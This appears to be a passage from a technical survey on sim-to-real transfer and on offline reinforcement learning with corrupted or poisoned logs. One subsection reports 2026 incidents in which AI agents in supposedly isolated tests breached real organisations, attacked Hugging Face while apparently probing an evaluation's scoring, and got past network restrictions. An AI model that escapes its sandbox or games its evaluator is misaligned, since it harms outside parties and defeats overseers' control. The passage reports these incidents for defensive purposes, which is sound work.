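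Friction and mass can take any value in a range, so real applications have infinitely many possible simulators. For this case, Chen and colleagues assume that similar simulators give the policy similar returns. Their bound divides its main term by the probability that a randomly drawn simulator is close to the real system. Suppose the real friction coefficient is 0.5 and "close" means within 0.05. With a range of 0.3 to 0.9, the probability is 1/6, which multiplies the main term by 6. Widening the range to 0.1 to 1.1 would raise this factor to 10. With ten independent parameters, each with a probability of 1/6, it would be about 60 million. Policies trained with many random parameters have still worked on real robots, so the bound is probably far too pessimistic for them.

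Experiments with the robot hand provide evidence for the effect of memory. The hand's policy used an LSTM, a network that carries information from one step to the next. In 10,000 simulated trials, the policy took longest on its first flip of the cube, then sped up by about 1.6 seconds to around 4 seconds per flip. When Akkaya and colleagues erased its memory during a trial, the next flip took longer and the policy then sped up again. They also trained a separate network to predict from the policy's memory whether the cube was larger or smaller than average. This network's accuracy rose from near chance at the start of a trial to over 80%. For the cube's mass, accuracy was only 50–60%, perhaps because mass matters less when the hand turns the cube slowly.

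### Privileged teachers and rapid motor adaptation

A simulator contains information that the real robot will never have, such as the exact friction under each foot. Developers can use this privileged information to make training easier. They train a teacher policy that receives it, then train a student policy to imitate the teacher from only the observations available on the real robot. Aljalbout and colleagues report that Radosavovic and others trained a humanoid robot to walk this way.

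The student can learn through DAgger, with the teacher as the expert. DAgger runs the student's policy before it is fully trained, but a fall in a simulator does no harm.

The weakness of this approach is that the teacher never needs to gather information. In the braking example, the teacher knows the friction and brakes at the right distance, so it never tests the brakes first, and a student that only imitates it won't learn to. One remedy is to combine imitation with reinforcement learning, as in the humanoid's training, so that the student can also earn reward for useful actions the teacher doesn't take.

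Another option is to give privileged information only to the network that estimates values during training. Akkaya and colleagues did this with the robot hand, giving the value network exact simulated positions and speeds while the policy received noisy measurements. The real robot needs only the policy, so the privileged information doesn't have to be available there.

Rapid motor adaptation (RMA) separates estimating the system's properties from choosing actions. During training, an encoder compresses the simulator's true parameters into a short list of numbers, which the policy receives along with its usual observations. A second network learns to estimate these numbers from the robot's recent states and actions. On the real robot, this network supplies the estimate and updates it as conditions change, so the robot can adapt without further training. But the estimate is only reliable for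 conditions similar to those in the simulator. If the simulator never included ice, for example, the network may estimate the properties of a wet road instead.

### Testing and adjusting

The first trials on the real system measure the policy's return and provide recordings that developers can use to repeat system identification, adjust the randomization ranges and train again. Some methods adjust the ranges without running a new policy. Aljalbout and colleagues cite work by Tiboni and others that estimates suitable ranges from a fixed set of real recordings. Such methods can use a log that is too limited to train a policy directly.

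Changes to the machine may require another round. In earlier work at OpenAI, a policy for turning the block averaged 18.8 successes on the real hand. When Akkaya and colleagues ran the same policy on their updated equipment, it averaged 4.0. They suggest that changes to both the equipment and the simulator caused the drop, but changing the simulator can't affect a policy that has already finished training. Some of the difference may also be chance, because there were only a few real trials.

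### Results on real robots

The 2019 robot hand that manipulated a Rubik's cube was an early demonstration that a policy trained in simulation could handle a complicated object. An existing program worked out how to solve the cube, and the learned policy had to carry out the moves. The researchers tested each policy ten times on the same full scramble, which is equivalent to a full solution and required 26 face turns and 17 flips.

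With sensors inside the cube to measure its face angles, the best policy completed at least half the sequence in six trials and the whole sequence in two. With cameras alone, it completed at least half in two trials and never the whole sequence. A policy trained with hand-set ranges didn't complete half in any trial, even with the sensors. Long sequences require very reliable moves, since a hand that succeeds at 96% of its moves would complete 43 in a row only 17% of the time.

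Training used about 13,000 years of simulated experience. The hand could still make some moves when the researchers put a rubber glove on it or tied some of its fingers together, but they didn't measure how often.

*Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning* (Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues, 2023) presented Swift, a system that flew a real drone using only onboard sensors. Swift was trained with reinforcement learning in simulation, along with data from the physical world. It raced three human champions, including the world champions of two international leagues, and won several races against each. This was strong evidence that policies can transfer even at the limits of a machine's performance, where small errors in the simulated forces matter most. But a race course is a known environment with a single task, so an accurate simulator is easier to build.

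The 2026 MolmoBot policies, from the research institute Ai2, had to handle a wider variety of objects and rooms. Scripted planners produced 1.7 million successful demonstrations in simulation, with random variation in lighting, textures, friction and camera position. The policies learned by imitating these demonstrations and used no data from a real robot, so the results are evidence about transfer from simulation but not about reinforcement learning.

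In the main test, a robot arm on a fixed base had to pick up an object and place it in or on another. Each policy made 120 attempts across four real settings. The strongest baseline was π0.5, which Physical Intelligence had trained on more than 10,000 hours of real-world data.

| Policy | Training data from robots | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| MolmoBot | Simulated only | 79.2% |
| MolmoBot-Pi0 | Simulated only | 46.7% |
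| π0.5 | Real-world data | 39.2% |
| π0, an earlier model | Real-world data | 9.2% |

MolmoBot-Pi0 has the same architecture as π0, so comparing the two gives the clearest evidence for the value of the simulated data. An appendix to *MolmoB0T* gives a success rate of 31.3% for π0.5, but the individual trials add up to 47 successes out of 120, or 39.2%.

Camera position explains part of MolmoBot's advantage. The baselines had trained mostly with cameras near the robot's shoulder, while MolmoBot had trained with many camera positions. In the kitchen, where the camera was in a position the baselines had trained with, MolmoBot succeeded in 21 of 30 attempts and π0.5 in 19. MolmoBot-Pi0 did worse than π0.5, so *MolmoB0T*'s description of its policies as comfortably better even in this setting is true only of some versions. In the cluttered version of the kitchen task, MolmoBot failed all six attempts,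 while π0.5 succeeded in four.

More variety in the simulated data did not always help. In separate tests of picking up objects, success on the real robot rose with the number of demonstrations. Adding more types of object improved results in simulation, but results on the real robot soon levelled off. Adding more simulated homes made little difference in simulation or on the real robot.

The researchers also tested a policy for opening doors, with much less success, on a robot with a torso, a head and two arms on a mobile base. The policy opened 77.7% of doors in simulation, but the real robot grasped the handle in only four of nine attempts and opened the door in two. Hardware faults affected five of the real attempts, and for safety the robot ran more slowly than in the simulated tests. Two of the three doors had handles on the right, which were uncommon in the training data, and the robot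 grasped these handles in only one of six attempts. It grasped the third door's handle, which was more common in the training data, in all three attempts. An obvious next step would be to generate more simulated doors with handles on the right.

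## Checking a simulator before trusting its results

Developers can check a simulator by running the same policies in simulation and on the real system, then comparing the results. MolmoBot's door-opening policy did much worse on the real robot than in simulation, so a developer who looked only at its simulated success rate would have overestimated its real performance.

### Right ranking, wrong numbers

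The performance gap, the absolute difference between a policy's simulated and real returns, describes one policy at a time. It therefore doesn't show whether the simulator ranks several policies correctly. Suppose three policies have these success rates:

| | Real robot | Simulator A | Simulator B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy 1 | 50% | 80% | 53% |
| Policy 2 | 56% | 86% | 60% |
| Policy 3 | 60% | 92% | 57% |

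Simulator A overestimates every policy by at least 30 points but ranks them correctly. This can happen when an error helps all policies about equally, for example if simulated objects are too easy to grip. Simulator B is never more than 4 points off, but it wrongly ranks policy 2 above policy 3 because its errors differ between the two policies, which are nearly equal in reality.

Simulator A is better for choosing among the policies. But if a policy must succeed 75% of the time before anyone uses it, all three would pass in A, while B would correctly rule them out. The absolute difference also doesn't show whether an estimate is too high or too low, and overestimates are usually more dangerous.

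### Paired runs and correlation

In *Sim2Real Predictivity*, Kadian, Truong and colleagues (2019) tested Habitat, a simulator for indoor navigation. They scanned a laboratory room with three layouts of obstacles and ran nine navigation policies along the same routes in the room and in its simulated copy. The 405 real runs took 40.5 hours.

They then calculated the correlation between simulated and real success rates across the policies. A correlation of 1 means that the points lie on a rising straight line, and 0 means that there is no linear relationship. With the settings from a 2019 competition, the correlation was only 0.18. All but one of the policies succeeded almost every time in simulation, while their real success rates varied widely.

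Changing one simulator setting, which controls what happens when the robot hits a wall, raised the correlation to 0.844. However, Kadian and colleagues found this change by trying 22 combinations of two settings on the same nine policies, so the correlation may be lower for new policies. The estimate is also imprecise because it uses only nine policies. By a standard approximation, its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.41 to 0.97, even without allowing for the tuning.

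Li, Hsu and colleagues (2024) presented SIMPLER, a set of simulated robot tasks, in *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation*. They wanted it only to get the relative performance of policies right. They point out that the correlation between simulated and real performance can be misleading. It is lower when the relationship isn't a straight line, even if the simulator ranks every policy correctly, and it can change greatly by chance when the policies are about equally good.

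They therefore added a measure called mean maximum rank violation. For each policy, it takes the largest gap in real performance between that policy and any other that the simulator wrongly ranks above or below it, then averages these gaps across all policies. Simulator B ranks policies 2 and 3 in the wrong order, and their real performance differs by 4 points, so its score is (0 + 4 + 4)/3, or about 2.7 points. Simulator A scores 0.

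SIMPLER's results correlated strongly with real ones for the policies of its time. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) tested it and two other simulators with five newer policies, which take camera images and written instructions as input. The table gives the correlation between simulated and real rankings for different changes to the task:

| Simulator | Appearance | Layout | Wording of instructions | New objects | Average |
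|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VLA-Arena | 0.00 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| SIMPLER | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.20 | Not tested | 0.40 |
| REALM | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

VLA-Arena ranked the policies in the same order as the real runs when the instructions changed. When the appearance of the scene changed, it ranked the policy that did best in real runs fourth and the one that did worst second. Some of these differences are probably due to chance, because there were five policies and only five real runs for each combination of policy, task and type of change. Still, a good correlation under one kind of change is weak evidence that the simulator's rankings will hold under another.

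### Reconstructed scenes

Recent simulators can copy a particular room rather than show a generic one. With *PolaRiS*, by Jain, Zhang and colleagues (2025), a user films a scene for a few minutes, and the program uses Gaussian splatting to rebuild it from many small coloured disks that it can display from any angle. A conventional physics engine still calculates how objects move and touch.

Across six scenes, the average correlation between simulated and real performance was 0.9, and the lowest was 0.81. To reach these figures, the policies needed brief extra training on simulated images, because small visual differences otherwise made the rankings unreliable. Too much of this training lowered the correlation. On LIBERO, an older benchmark, nearly all the policies scored between 90% and 95%, although some performed well on the real robot and others performed poorly.

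Correlations also depend on the task. *MolmoSpaces* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.96 for picking up objects, based on 752 real tasks, but less certain results for opening and closing things. *X2Real* (2026) reports 0.96 for general manipulation and 0.74 across all its tasks. In one task, putting a spoon into a bowl, the policy succeeded in 100% of real attempts and 80% of simulated ones, but it succeeded in different ways in the two settings. Success rates don't show this difference, so developers should also watch recordings from both.

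### Video world models

A video world model can replace both the physics engine and the graphics, since it generates the images that should follow each action. Its typical fault is what *ProWorld* (2026) calls an interaction hallucination, such as showing a successful lift after a missed grasp.

This fault inflates the predicted success of bad policies most. In *DreamTrue* (2026), the line fitted to the baseline models' predictions puts the success rate of a policy that always fails at about 9%, and that of a policy that succeeds 90% of the time at 91%. The paper's improved model reduced the average error from 12.9 to 7.1 points. These errors were measured against a conventional simulator, so the error against a real robot may differ.

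Some papers report very high correlations between simulated and real-robot results. *ProWorld* reports 0.95 over three policies and four tasks, and *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) reports 0.983 over six policies. But in the six-policy test, the simulator received each policy's sequence of actions in advance, so the policies didn't have to react to generated images. GPT-5, an AI model, judged whether each video showed a success. Automatic judges add their own errors, and *RoboWorld* (2026) found its judge more lenient than people. Jain and colleagues tested Ctrl-World, an open video model, in more varied scenes and had people score the videos. They found that the model clearly misranked policies.

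Even a model that predicts success rates fairly well may be wrong about why policies fail. *WorldFailBench* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) compared seven video models with a conventional simulator. The best model's results had a correlation with the simulator's of 0.60 for success rates, but only 0.05 for the stage at which policies failed. Repeating the runs in the simulator gave correlations of 0.94 and 0.90, so chance explains little of the difference.

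Zhang and colleagues also looked for small changes to a scene that sharply reduced a policy's success rate. For example, turning a bottle another 20 degrees lowered one policy's success from 100% to 0%. Four of the seven models predicted an improvement, one predicted no change, and two predicted a drop of 20 points. Across 60 such changes, 95.2% of the models' predictions understated the effect. Some understatement is expected because Zhang and colleagues selected changes with large effects. But a model that misses these drops can't reliably show where a policy stops being safe.

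### How policies exploit the simulator

The correlation in Habitat was low partly because the simulated robot, like characters in many video games, slid along walls it hit instead of stopping. Policies learned to use this to cut corners, and some of their routes appeared to pass through walls. The real robot stopped whenever it touched an obstacle, so the same behaviour failed.

Learned models have similar faults. In *Coupled Local and Global World Models for Efficient First Order RL* (2026), a humanoid robot had to grasp and lift a box. In the world model, one policy learned to pull the box closer without touching it. The researchers ran this policy on the real robot and used recordings of what happened to correct the model. Deliberately running a faulty policy is reasonable with a light box, but not with a patient or a power plant.

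*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) defines exploitation as a reversed ranking, in which the model rates one policy above another that is better in reality. The paper considers the set of all policies, including those that change from step to step. If these aren't all equally good in reality, it proves that the model must do one of three things: rank every policy exactly as reality does, rate them all the same, or reverse at least one pair. A model therefore can't make only harmless errors, such as rating a few unequal policies the same. But the theorem doesn't show how much a reversal lowers return or whether training will find it.

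A result that is too good, such as a route shorter than the shortest possible one, is a warning sign. Developers can also switch off a suspicious feature and repeat the test. One Habitat policy scored 0.80 for efficient navigation when the simulator allowed sliding and 0.44 when it didn't, compared with 0.58 on the real robot. Another easy check is to run the policy in a second simulator with a different physics engine, which is less likely to have the same fault.

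*Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) proposes a more systematic method, which is to search for the policy whose simulated and real values differ most. The real values must come either from live trials or from off-policy evaluation, whose estimates are uncertain.

SIMPLER and *PolaRiS* reported correlations mainly for policies that had learned from real data, which had little opportunity to exploit the simulator's faults. A policy trained for millions of steps in the same simulator has had that opportunity, so a correlation of 0.9 for the other policies may not apply to it. *World Models for Robotic Manipulation* (2026), a survey, accordingly calls training or searching for a policy inside a world model the most stringent test of that model's reliability. Developers should include policies trained in the simulator in their paired runs.

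### How many real trials are enough

Real trials measure real-world performance directly, but there are usually few of them. A policy that succeeds in 63 of 70 runs has an observed success rate of 90%, but NVIDIA calculates an exact 95% confidence interval of 80.5% to 95.9%. With 1,030 runs and the same success rate, the interval narrows to 88.0% to 91.8%. MolmoBot opened doors in two of nine real attempts, which gives an interval of 3% to 60%. Its success rate in simulation was 77.7%, so the gap between simulation and reality could be from about 18 to 75 points.

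Comparing two policies takes even more runs. A developer needs about 200 runs of each policy to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between success rates of 80% and 90%.

Simulated runs can reduce this number somewhat. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) combines many simulated runs with a few real ones in randomly chosen settings. In its simplest form, the method adds a correction to the simulated success rate:

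estimate = average simulated result + average of (real − simulated) in the paired runs

Suppose a policy succeeds in 90% of 1,000 simulated runs. In 70 further paired runs, it succeeds 63 times in simulation and 56 times in reality, and every run that succeeds in reality also succeeds in simulation. Subtracting this 10-point gap from 90% gives an estimated real success rate of 80%, with a margin of error of about 7 points either way. The 70 real runs alone would give a margin of about 9 points, and it would take about 116 real runs to match the narrower margin without the simulator. If the simulated results were unrelated to the real ones, this simple version of the method would give a wider margin than the real runs alone.

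Rare failures are much harder to measure. If n runs produce no failures, the 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate is roughly 3/n. After 300 runs without a failure, the true rate could still be about 1%, which at 1,000 uses a day would mean about ten failures daily.

To show that a severe failure happens less than once in 10,000 runs, a developer would need about 30,000 runs without one. At six minutes each, as in the Habitat tests, that is 125 days of continuous running. If one run fails this way, the total needed rises to about 47,000. If the developer changes the policy to fix the fault, the old runs no longer count directly, because they tested a different policy. These figures assume that the runs are independent and resemble actual use.

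A simulator can easily produce 30,000 runs, but they only show how often the policy fails in the simulator. If the simulator leaves out the cause of a rare failure, such as a connector that vibration works loose, more runs won't reveal that failure. The correction from paired runs won't help unless the failure happens during one of the few real trials. For severe failures, developers therefore need other protection, such as physical limits on the machine or a backup controller that doesn't depend on the policy.

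### Nobody knows how accurate is accurate enough

Benjamin Recht argues in *Reticulating Splines*, a post on his blog argmin, that nobody can state in advance how accurate a simulator must be. More detail doesn't always help, and he cites a study of autonomous driving in which a simple, inaccurate model worked as well as a more detailed one. But two systems that behave almost identically on their own can behave completely differently once a controller reacts to their output. A model has to be right in certain places, and engineers usually can't know beforehand which ones.

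Recordings may not settle the matter, because expensive robots normally run with a controller switched on for safety. Suppose the state x of a machine follows

next x = a·x + b·u

where u is the control signal, and the existing controller always sets u = −0.5x. A machine with a = 1 and b = 1 then halves x at every step. So does a machine with a = 1.5 and b = 2, because 1.5 − 2 × 0.5 is also 0.5. The recordings are identical, and a simulator based on either machine fits them perfectly.

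If the new policy sets u = −1.5x, the first machine multiplies x by −0.5 at each step, so x shrinks toward zero. The second multiplies x by −1.5, so x grows in magnitude until something breaks. Only data with a different control signal could have distinguished the two machines, and collecting it requires at least a little exploration on the real system.

According to Recht, practitioners deal with simulator errors by deploying the policy, finding out what goes wrong, adding the missing effect to the simulator, and training again. He acknowledges that this has worked well so far. World Labs' *Building Worlds That Train Robots* (2026) describes a commercial version of this loop and claims that the company's simulations predict which policies will do better and where they will fail. Repairing the simulator this way makes sense when mistakes have minor consequences. But it is still trial and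 error on the real system, with longer pauses between trials, so it can't be the main safeguard where a single failure is unacceptable.

### When the test environment isn't isolated

Training in simulation also assumes that mistakes there have no effect outside the simulation. This is a safe assumption for a program that only calculates braking distances, but less so for AI agents that operate computers, because their test environments contain working software, and sometimes only access restrictions separate those environments from real systems.

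Such restrictions failed several times in 2026. In its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), OpenAI concluded that its own agents had probably carried out a July attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face had disclosed the attack four days before OpenAI reached that conclusion. METR, which evaluates AI systems, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 700 of some 1,200 supposedly isolated agents took part. The agents seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the evaluation's scoring program worked. This resembles simulator exploitation, except that it affected a real company.

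On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests going back to April (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, 2026). In September, an agent in an OpenAI training run got past network restrictions and contacted an outside chatbot, and OpenAI stopped the run (Press Trust of India, *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, 2026).

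Developers should therefore test how well an environment is isolated before training an agent in it. They can check which outside systems are reachable, remove real passwords and data, monitor outgoing connections, and make sure someone can stop the run quickly. A record without breaches has the same statistical limits as a robot's record without failures, and is weak evidence about a more capable agent.

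## Learning when some of the data is wrong or poisoned

Developers can check a simulator against measurements of the real system, but a log is often the only set of measurements they have, so it is harder to check. Most of the training and value-estimation methods covered so far treat every record as true, so a false record can distort both the policy and the estimate of its return.

### Faults, labelling errors and poisoning

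Any of the four parts of a record can be wrong:

| Part of the record | An accidental error | Effect on the learner |
|---|---|---|
| State | A thermometer drifts by two degrees | Links the outcome to the wrong situation |
| Action | A nurse enters the prescribed dose, but the patient received half | Credits or blames the wrong action, and a clone copies it |
| Reward | An electricity meter reads zero every night | Misjudges how good the action was, though a clone ignores rewards |
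| Next state | A clerk mixes up two patients' files | Passes back the value of a state that never followed |

Faults and labelling errors are often roughly random and partly cancel out. But some are systematic, like the broken meter's, and searching for records that differ from their neighbours won't find them.

In *Multi-Level Certified Defense Against Poisoning Attacks in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Liu, Cullen and colleagues (2025) measure deliberate poisoning in two ways, depending on the attacker's access. They count altered episodes if the attacker interferes during data collection, because one change can affect the rest of an episode. If the attacker edits the finished log, they count altered records, because only those records are affected. Preference labels for language models can also be poisoned. Adversarial disturbances in a simulator differ from poisoning because they prepare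 a policy for trouble while it is running.

### How much harm a small fraction can do

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Corruption-Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning*, model contamination as an adversary who can read the whole log of N records and replace up to a fraction ε of them with anything.

Suppose an action has twenty recorded rewards, nineteen genuine ones of 1 and a false one of −99. The mean is (19 − 99)/20 = −4, so a single false record makes a good action look bad. The median is still 1, and it stays at 1 as long as more than half of the rewards are genuine.

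That condition can fail even if almost all of the log is clean. An opponent who alters 1% of 100,000 records changes 1,000 of them. If operators rarely visited a state and it has only 200 records, altering 101 makes most of them false, and 1,000 changes are enough to do this in nine such states. Thin coverage therefore makes poisoning easier as well as making estimates less precise. *Collapsing Sequence-Level Data-Policy Coverage via Poisoning Attack in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Zhou, Man and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments in which altering 1% of the data cut the trained agent's performance by 90%.

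Zhang and colleagues prove that some of this loss is unavoidable. Suppose the 100,000 records cover 500 state-action pairs, with 200 records each, and rewards lie between 0 and 1. Ten false records can shift one pair's average reward by up to 10/200 = 0.05. Now suppose the learner sees an average of 0.55 for one action and 0.525 for another. The first action's true average could be 0.55, or it could be 0.50 with false records raising it. The learner can't tell which, so whichever action it chooses, it loses 0.025 per step in one of the two cases.

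With S states, A actions and H steps, the worst-case loss is at least SAHε/2. For problems described by d features, it is of order dHε. This holds even if the opponent can alter only rewards and the learner chose in advance how to distribute its data. In ordinary robust statistics, the error need not grow with the number of dimensions. It does here because an offline learner has to estimate a separate reward for every state-action pair, and the opponent can concentrate all his changes on one pair. Zhang and colleagues conclude that robustness is impossible in the worst case once d reaches 1/ε, which is only 100 features at 1% contamination.

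How well a learner can do depends on coverage. If the log covers everything, their algorithm replaces ordinary regression with a robust version. With unlimited data and rewards that aren't too noisy, this limits the loss to the order of H³ε/ξ. In a table of values, ξ is the share of the rarest state-action pair. The guarantee is useful only if ε is below ξ. In the log of the heated house, ξ was 0.5%, so contamination of 1% is too much.

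If the log covers only some policies well, the algorithm needs a pessimistic penalty, and the bound on the loss grows with √(κε). For a table of values, κ is the concentrability coefficient of the policy the learner is compared with. In the heated house, κ was 1.1 for "always heat" and 180 for "never heat", so the bound is about 13 times larger for "never heat". These bounds are not tight, and the true loss may grow more slowly as ε rises.

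The penalty has to include ε, so the developer must know ε or a good upper limit. Zhang and colleagues show that no algorithm can avoid this requirement. Suppose option A makes up 1% of a log and its reward is always 1, while option B makes up the rest and averages 0.5. If the log is clean, A is better, but if an opponent altered 1% of the records, A's real reward may be 0. A learner that finds the best option in every clean log must choose A, so it loses 0.5 per step if the log was altered this way. More data with the same proportions doesn't help, whereas a live learner could try A a few more times.

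One way to estimate ε is to check a random sample of records against an independent source, such as paper charts or electricity bills. If 3,000 sampled records contain no errors, the 95% upper limit on ε is about 0.1%, by the rule used earlier for rare failures. Even 0.1% of 100,000 records is 100 changes, enough to alter half of the records in the rarely visited state.

### Reducing the influence of outliers

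In *Towards Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning under Diverse Data Corruption*, Yang, Zhong and colleagues (2023) added random noise to the states, actions, rewards or next states in 30% of the records in simulated robot logs. Two leading methods that base their pessimism on ensembles of Q-networks performed much worse as a result. IQL, which trains its policy by weighted imitation, was robust to three of the four types of corruption but not to altered next states. Behaviour cloning lost only 0.4% of its performance on average, though its performance was lower to begin with because it ignores future rewards.

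Yang and colleagues attribute IQL's resilience mainly to the imitation step. They bound the return IQL loses to corruption by a term proportional to √(Mζ/N), where M measures how well the data covers the policy, ζ is the total corruption and N is the number of records in the log. As the log grows, this term shrinks to zero if ζ grows more slowly than N. It doesn't shrink if a fixed share of the records is false, which agrees with the result of Zhang and colleagues. The proof assumes that IQL has learned the correct state values, which corrupted data makes harder.

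Altered next states do more damage because the training target, r + γV(s′), then contains the value of the wrong next state. A few targets end up very far from the rest, and squared error gives them great weight. Yang and colleagues propose Robust IQL, which makes three changes.

First, it rescales all measurements to a common range so that those with large values don't dominate. Second, it trains the Q-networks with the Huber loss, which is quadratic for errors up to a threshold δ and linear beyond it. With δ = 1, the best single estimate for the twenty rewards in the earlier example is 0.95, compared with −4 for squared error. It would still be 0.95 if the false reward were −9,999.

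The third change is in how the method handles disagreement between Q-networks. Standard IQL takes the lower of two estimates, so one estimate that is far too low determines the result. Robust IQL trains more networks and takes a low quantile of their estimates, which is still pessimistic but less sensitive to a single bad estimate. If five networks give −40, 8, 9, 10 and 11, the minimum is −40 but the 25% quantile is 8. Yang and colleagues report that the combined method performed robustly under all the types of corruption they tried.

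Robust losses can hide real dangers, which is a more serious problem in a hospital than in a robot simulation. The reward of −99 might be genuine. If the action causes a disaster once in twenty times, its expected reward is −4, but neither the median nor the Huber estimate reveals the danger. Nobody can tell from the numbers alone whether the reward is an error, so somebody should check the most extreme records before training with a method that reduces their influence.

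### Comparing the log with trusted records

Developers sometimes have a few episodes that they trust, for example from commissioning a machine under supervision. Pandian and Baheri (2025), in *Density-Ratio Weighted Behavioral Cloning*, use such a set to decide how much weight each episode in the main log should get:

1. Train a classifier to tell trusted episodes from those in the main log. Its output p is the estimated probability that an episode belongs to the trusted set.
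2. Give each logged episode the weight p/(1 − p), but never less than 0.001 or more than 2.
3. Clone the behaviour in the main log using these weights.

An episode with p = 0.2 gets a weight of 0.25, and one with p = 0.9 would get 9 but is capped at 2. The method doesn't need to know how the data was corrupted. Its error bound doesn't depend on the corrupted fraction α as long as the cap is at least 1/(1 − α). A cap of 2 meets this condition when up to 50% of the data is corrupted. At 80%, the cap would have to be at least 5, and larger weights make the rest of the bound worse.

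On four simulated robots, the method kept more than 80% of the performance it had with clean data when up to 60% of the episodes were corrupted. Ordinary cloning kept roughly half at 60% corruption. However, the trusted set contained 20% of the expert episodes, which is a lot for a person to verify. The comparison also left out the obvious alternative of cloning only the trusted episodes.

The weighted method still scored above 10,000 on HalfCheetah when the actions in every episode were corrupted, while ordinary cloning scored about 2,500. This is hard to explain because weighting can favour good episodes over bad ones only if there are good ones, and the main log had none left. Until someone reproduces the higher score, the results at moderate contamination are better evidence for the method.

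### When only a few measurements matter

The bounds of Zhang and colleagues become useless when a log has more features than records, such as a log of a few hundred patients with thousands of measurements each. Tran, Nika and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Offline Reinforcement Learning with Corruption Robustness*, assume that only s of the d features, unknown in advance, affect rewards and next states. When the log covers one good policy, their bound has √(sκε) in place of √(dκε). If 10 features out of 10,000 matter, this term is about 32 times smaller.

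Tran and colleagues apply pessimism to the estimated value of a whole policy, because simply putting a sparse robust regression into the earlier algorithm doesn't work. That algorithm subtracts a penalty at every state-action pair, and when the relevant features are unknown, the penalties have to be so large that the guarantee is lost.

Greater accuracy also takes more computing time. The more accurate estimator's squared error grows in proportion to ε, but it has to search through subsets of features, which is impractical for large problems. A faster alternative's error grows with √ε, which is ten times ε at 1% contamination. The results also require rewards and transitions to be linear in the features, so they don't carry over directly to deep networks.

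### Certificates

Certified methods calculate how much poisoning a particular trained policy can withstand, which general bounds can't do. *COPA* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2022) presented the first such method for offline reinforcement learning. The method divides the log's episodes into separate groups, trains one policy on each group, and chooses each action by a vote among the policies. An episode's group depends only on the episode itself, so adding or removing one episode affects one policy, and replacing one can affect two.

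Suppose that of 50 policies, 38 vote to brake and 12 vote to continue. Each changed policy can switch one vote from braking to continuing, which narrows the lead of 26 by 2. Braking still leads by 2 after 12 such switches, so the car brakes even if an opponent adds or removes any 12 episodes, or replaces any 6. The certificate is weak at states where the vote is close. Wu and colleagues therefore also count votes from the preceding few moments, since the right action often stays the same for a while.

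This certificate guarantees only that the action is the same as it would have been without the poisoning, so the action may still be wrong. Voting also leaves each policy with only a fraction of the data to learn from.

Liu and colleagues use differential privacy, a technique developed to stop a trained program from revealing individual records. It adds noise during training so that no record or episode has much influence on the result. They train 50 policies this way, again certify each action from their votes, and add a lower bound on the average return:

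return after poisoning ≥ e^(−k) · (J − bδ)

J is the return of the policy trained on the clean log, b is the highest possible return, and k and δ describe how far the permitted number of changes can shift the outcome of training. With J = 80, b = 100, k = 0.5 and δ = 0.001, the bound is 48.5.

The following results are for two Atari games, with DQN as the training algorithm. The last column gives the number of altered episodes that the action certificate tolerates, averaged over states.

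| Game | Method | Return without poisoning | Altered episodes tolerated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway | No protection | 20.1 | None certified |
| Freeway | COPA | 16.4 | 10.1 |
| Freeway | Noisy training, medium | 16.6 | 58.7 |
| Freeway | Noisy training, high | 16.0 | 102.4 |
| Breakout | No protection | 385.4 | None certified |
| Breakout | COPA | 325.7 | 6.6 |
| Breakout | Noisy training, medium | 320.8 | 7.6 |
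| Breakout | Noisy training, high | 268.4 | 16.9 |

Liu and colleagues describe their certificates as about five times larger than COPA's, but that figure refers to the largest value at any state. The average advantage in Breakout was small when the two methods had similar returns without poisoning. Protection also reduced returns substantially in every case. With another training algorithm, high noise lowered the Breakout return from 389.3 to 102.7.

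They certify that the return falls by no more than half with 7.17% of episodes altered in Freeway (about 70 of 976) and 2.05% in Breakout (about 75 of 3,648). They give COPA's equivalents as 0.008% and 0.0075%, but 0.008% of 976 is less than a tenth of an episode, so the percentages probably come from logs of different sizes. COPA's return certificate is narrower. It works only for discrete actions in systems without randomness, and its search grows so fast that it covered only 400 of Freeway's 2,000 steps.

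Another practical limitation of the return bound is that estimating J requires trial runs, which someone with only a log can't do. Liu and colleagues played each game 500 times with the trained policies. If the log may already be poisoned, 500 runs of the policy trained on it would measure its return directly, without a certificate. The bound is most useful for judging a training procedure in advance, using a clean log and a simulator. The action certificates require no trial runs, and they also work for a suspect log because the guarantee applies in both directions.

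### Good policies from wrong rewards

*Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Misra and colleagues, 2023) reports that wrong rewards often did surprisingly little harm. The researchers replaced every reward in a log with zero, a random number between 0 and 1, or the negative of the true reward. They trained about 16,000 policies with five offline methods. On several logs from Hopper, the one-legged robot, policies trained on wrong rewards hopped better than both the behaviour policy and a clone of it. A few also beat policies trained on the true rewards.

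Li and colleagues attribute this to pessimism combined with a helpful bias in the data. Episodes in these logs end when the robot falls, so the logs don't cover what happens afterwards. A pessimistic learner assumes the worst about anything the logs don't cover, so it learns to keep the robot upright for as long as possible. In Hopper's logs, the longest episodes also tend to have the highest returns.

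Suppose γ is 0.9 and the learner assigns a reward of −1 per step, or −10 in total, to anything unfamiliar. If all recorded rewards are zero, staying upright is worth 0 and falling on the next step is worth 0.9 × (−10) = −9. Now suppose the true reward for hopping is 0.5 per step and somebody reverses its sign. Staying upright is then worth −0.5/(1 − 0.9) = −5 and falling is worth −0.5 − 9 = −9.5, so the learner still chooses to stay upright.

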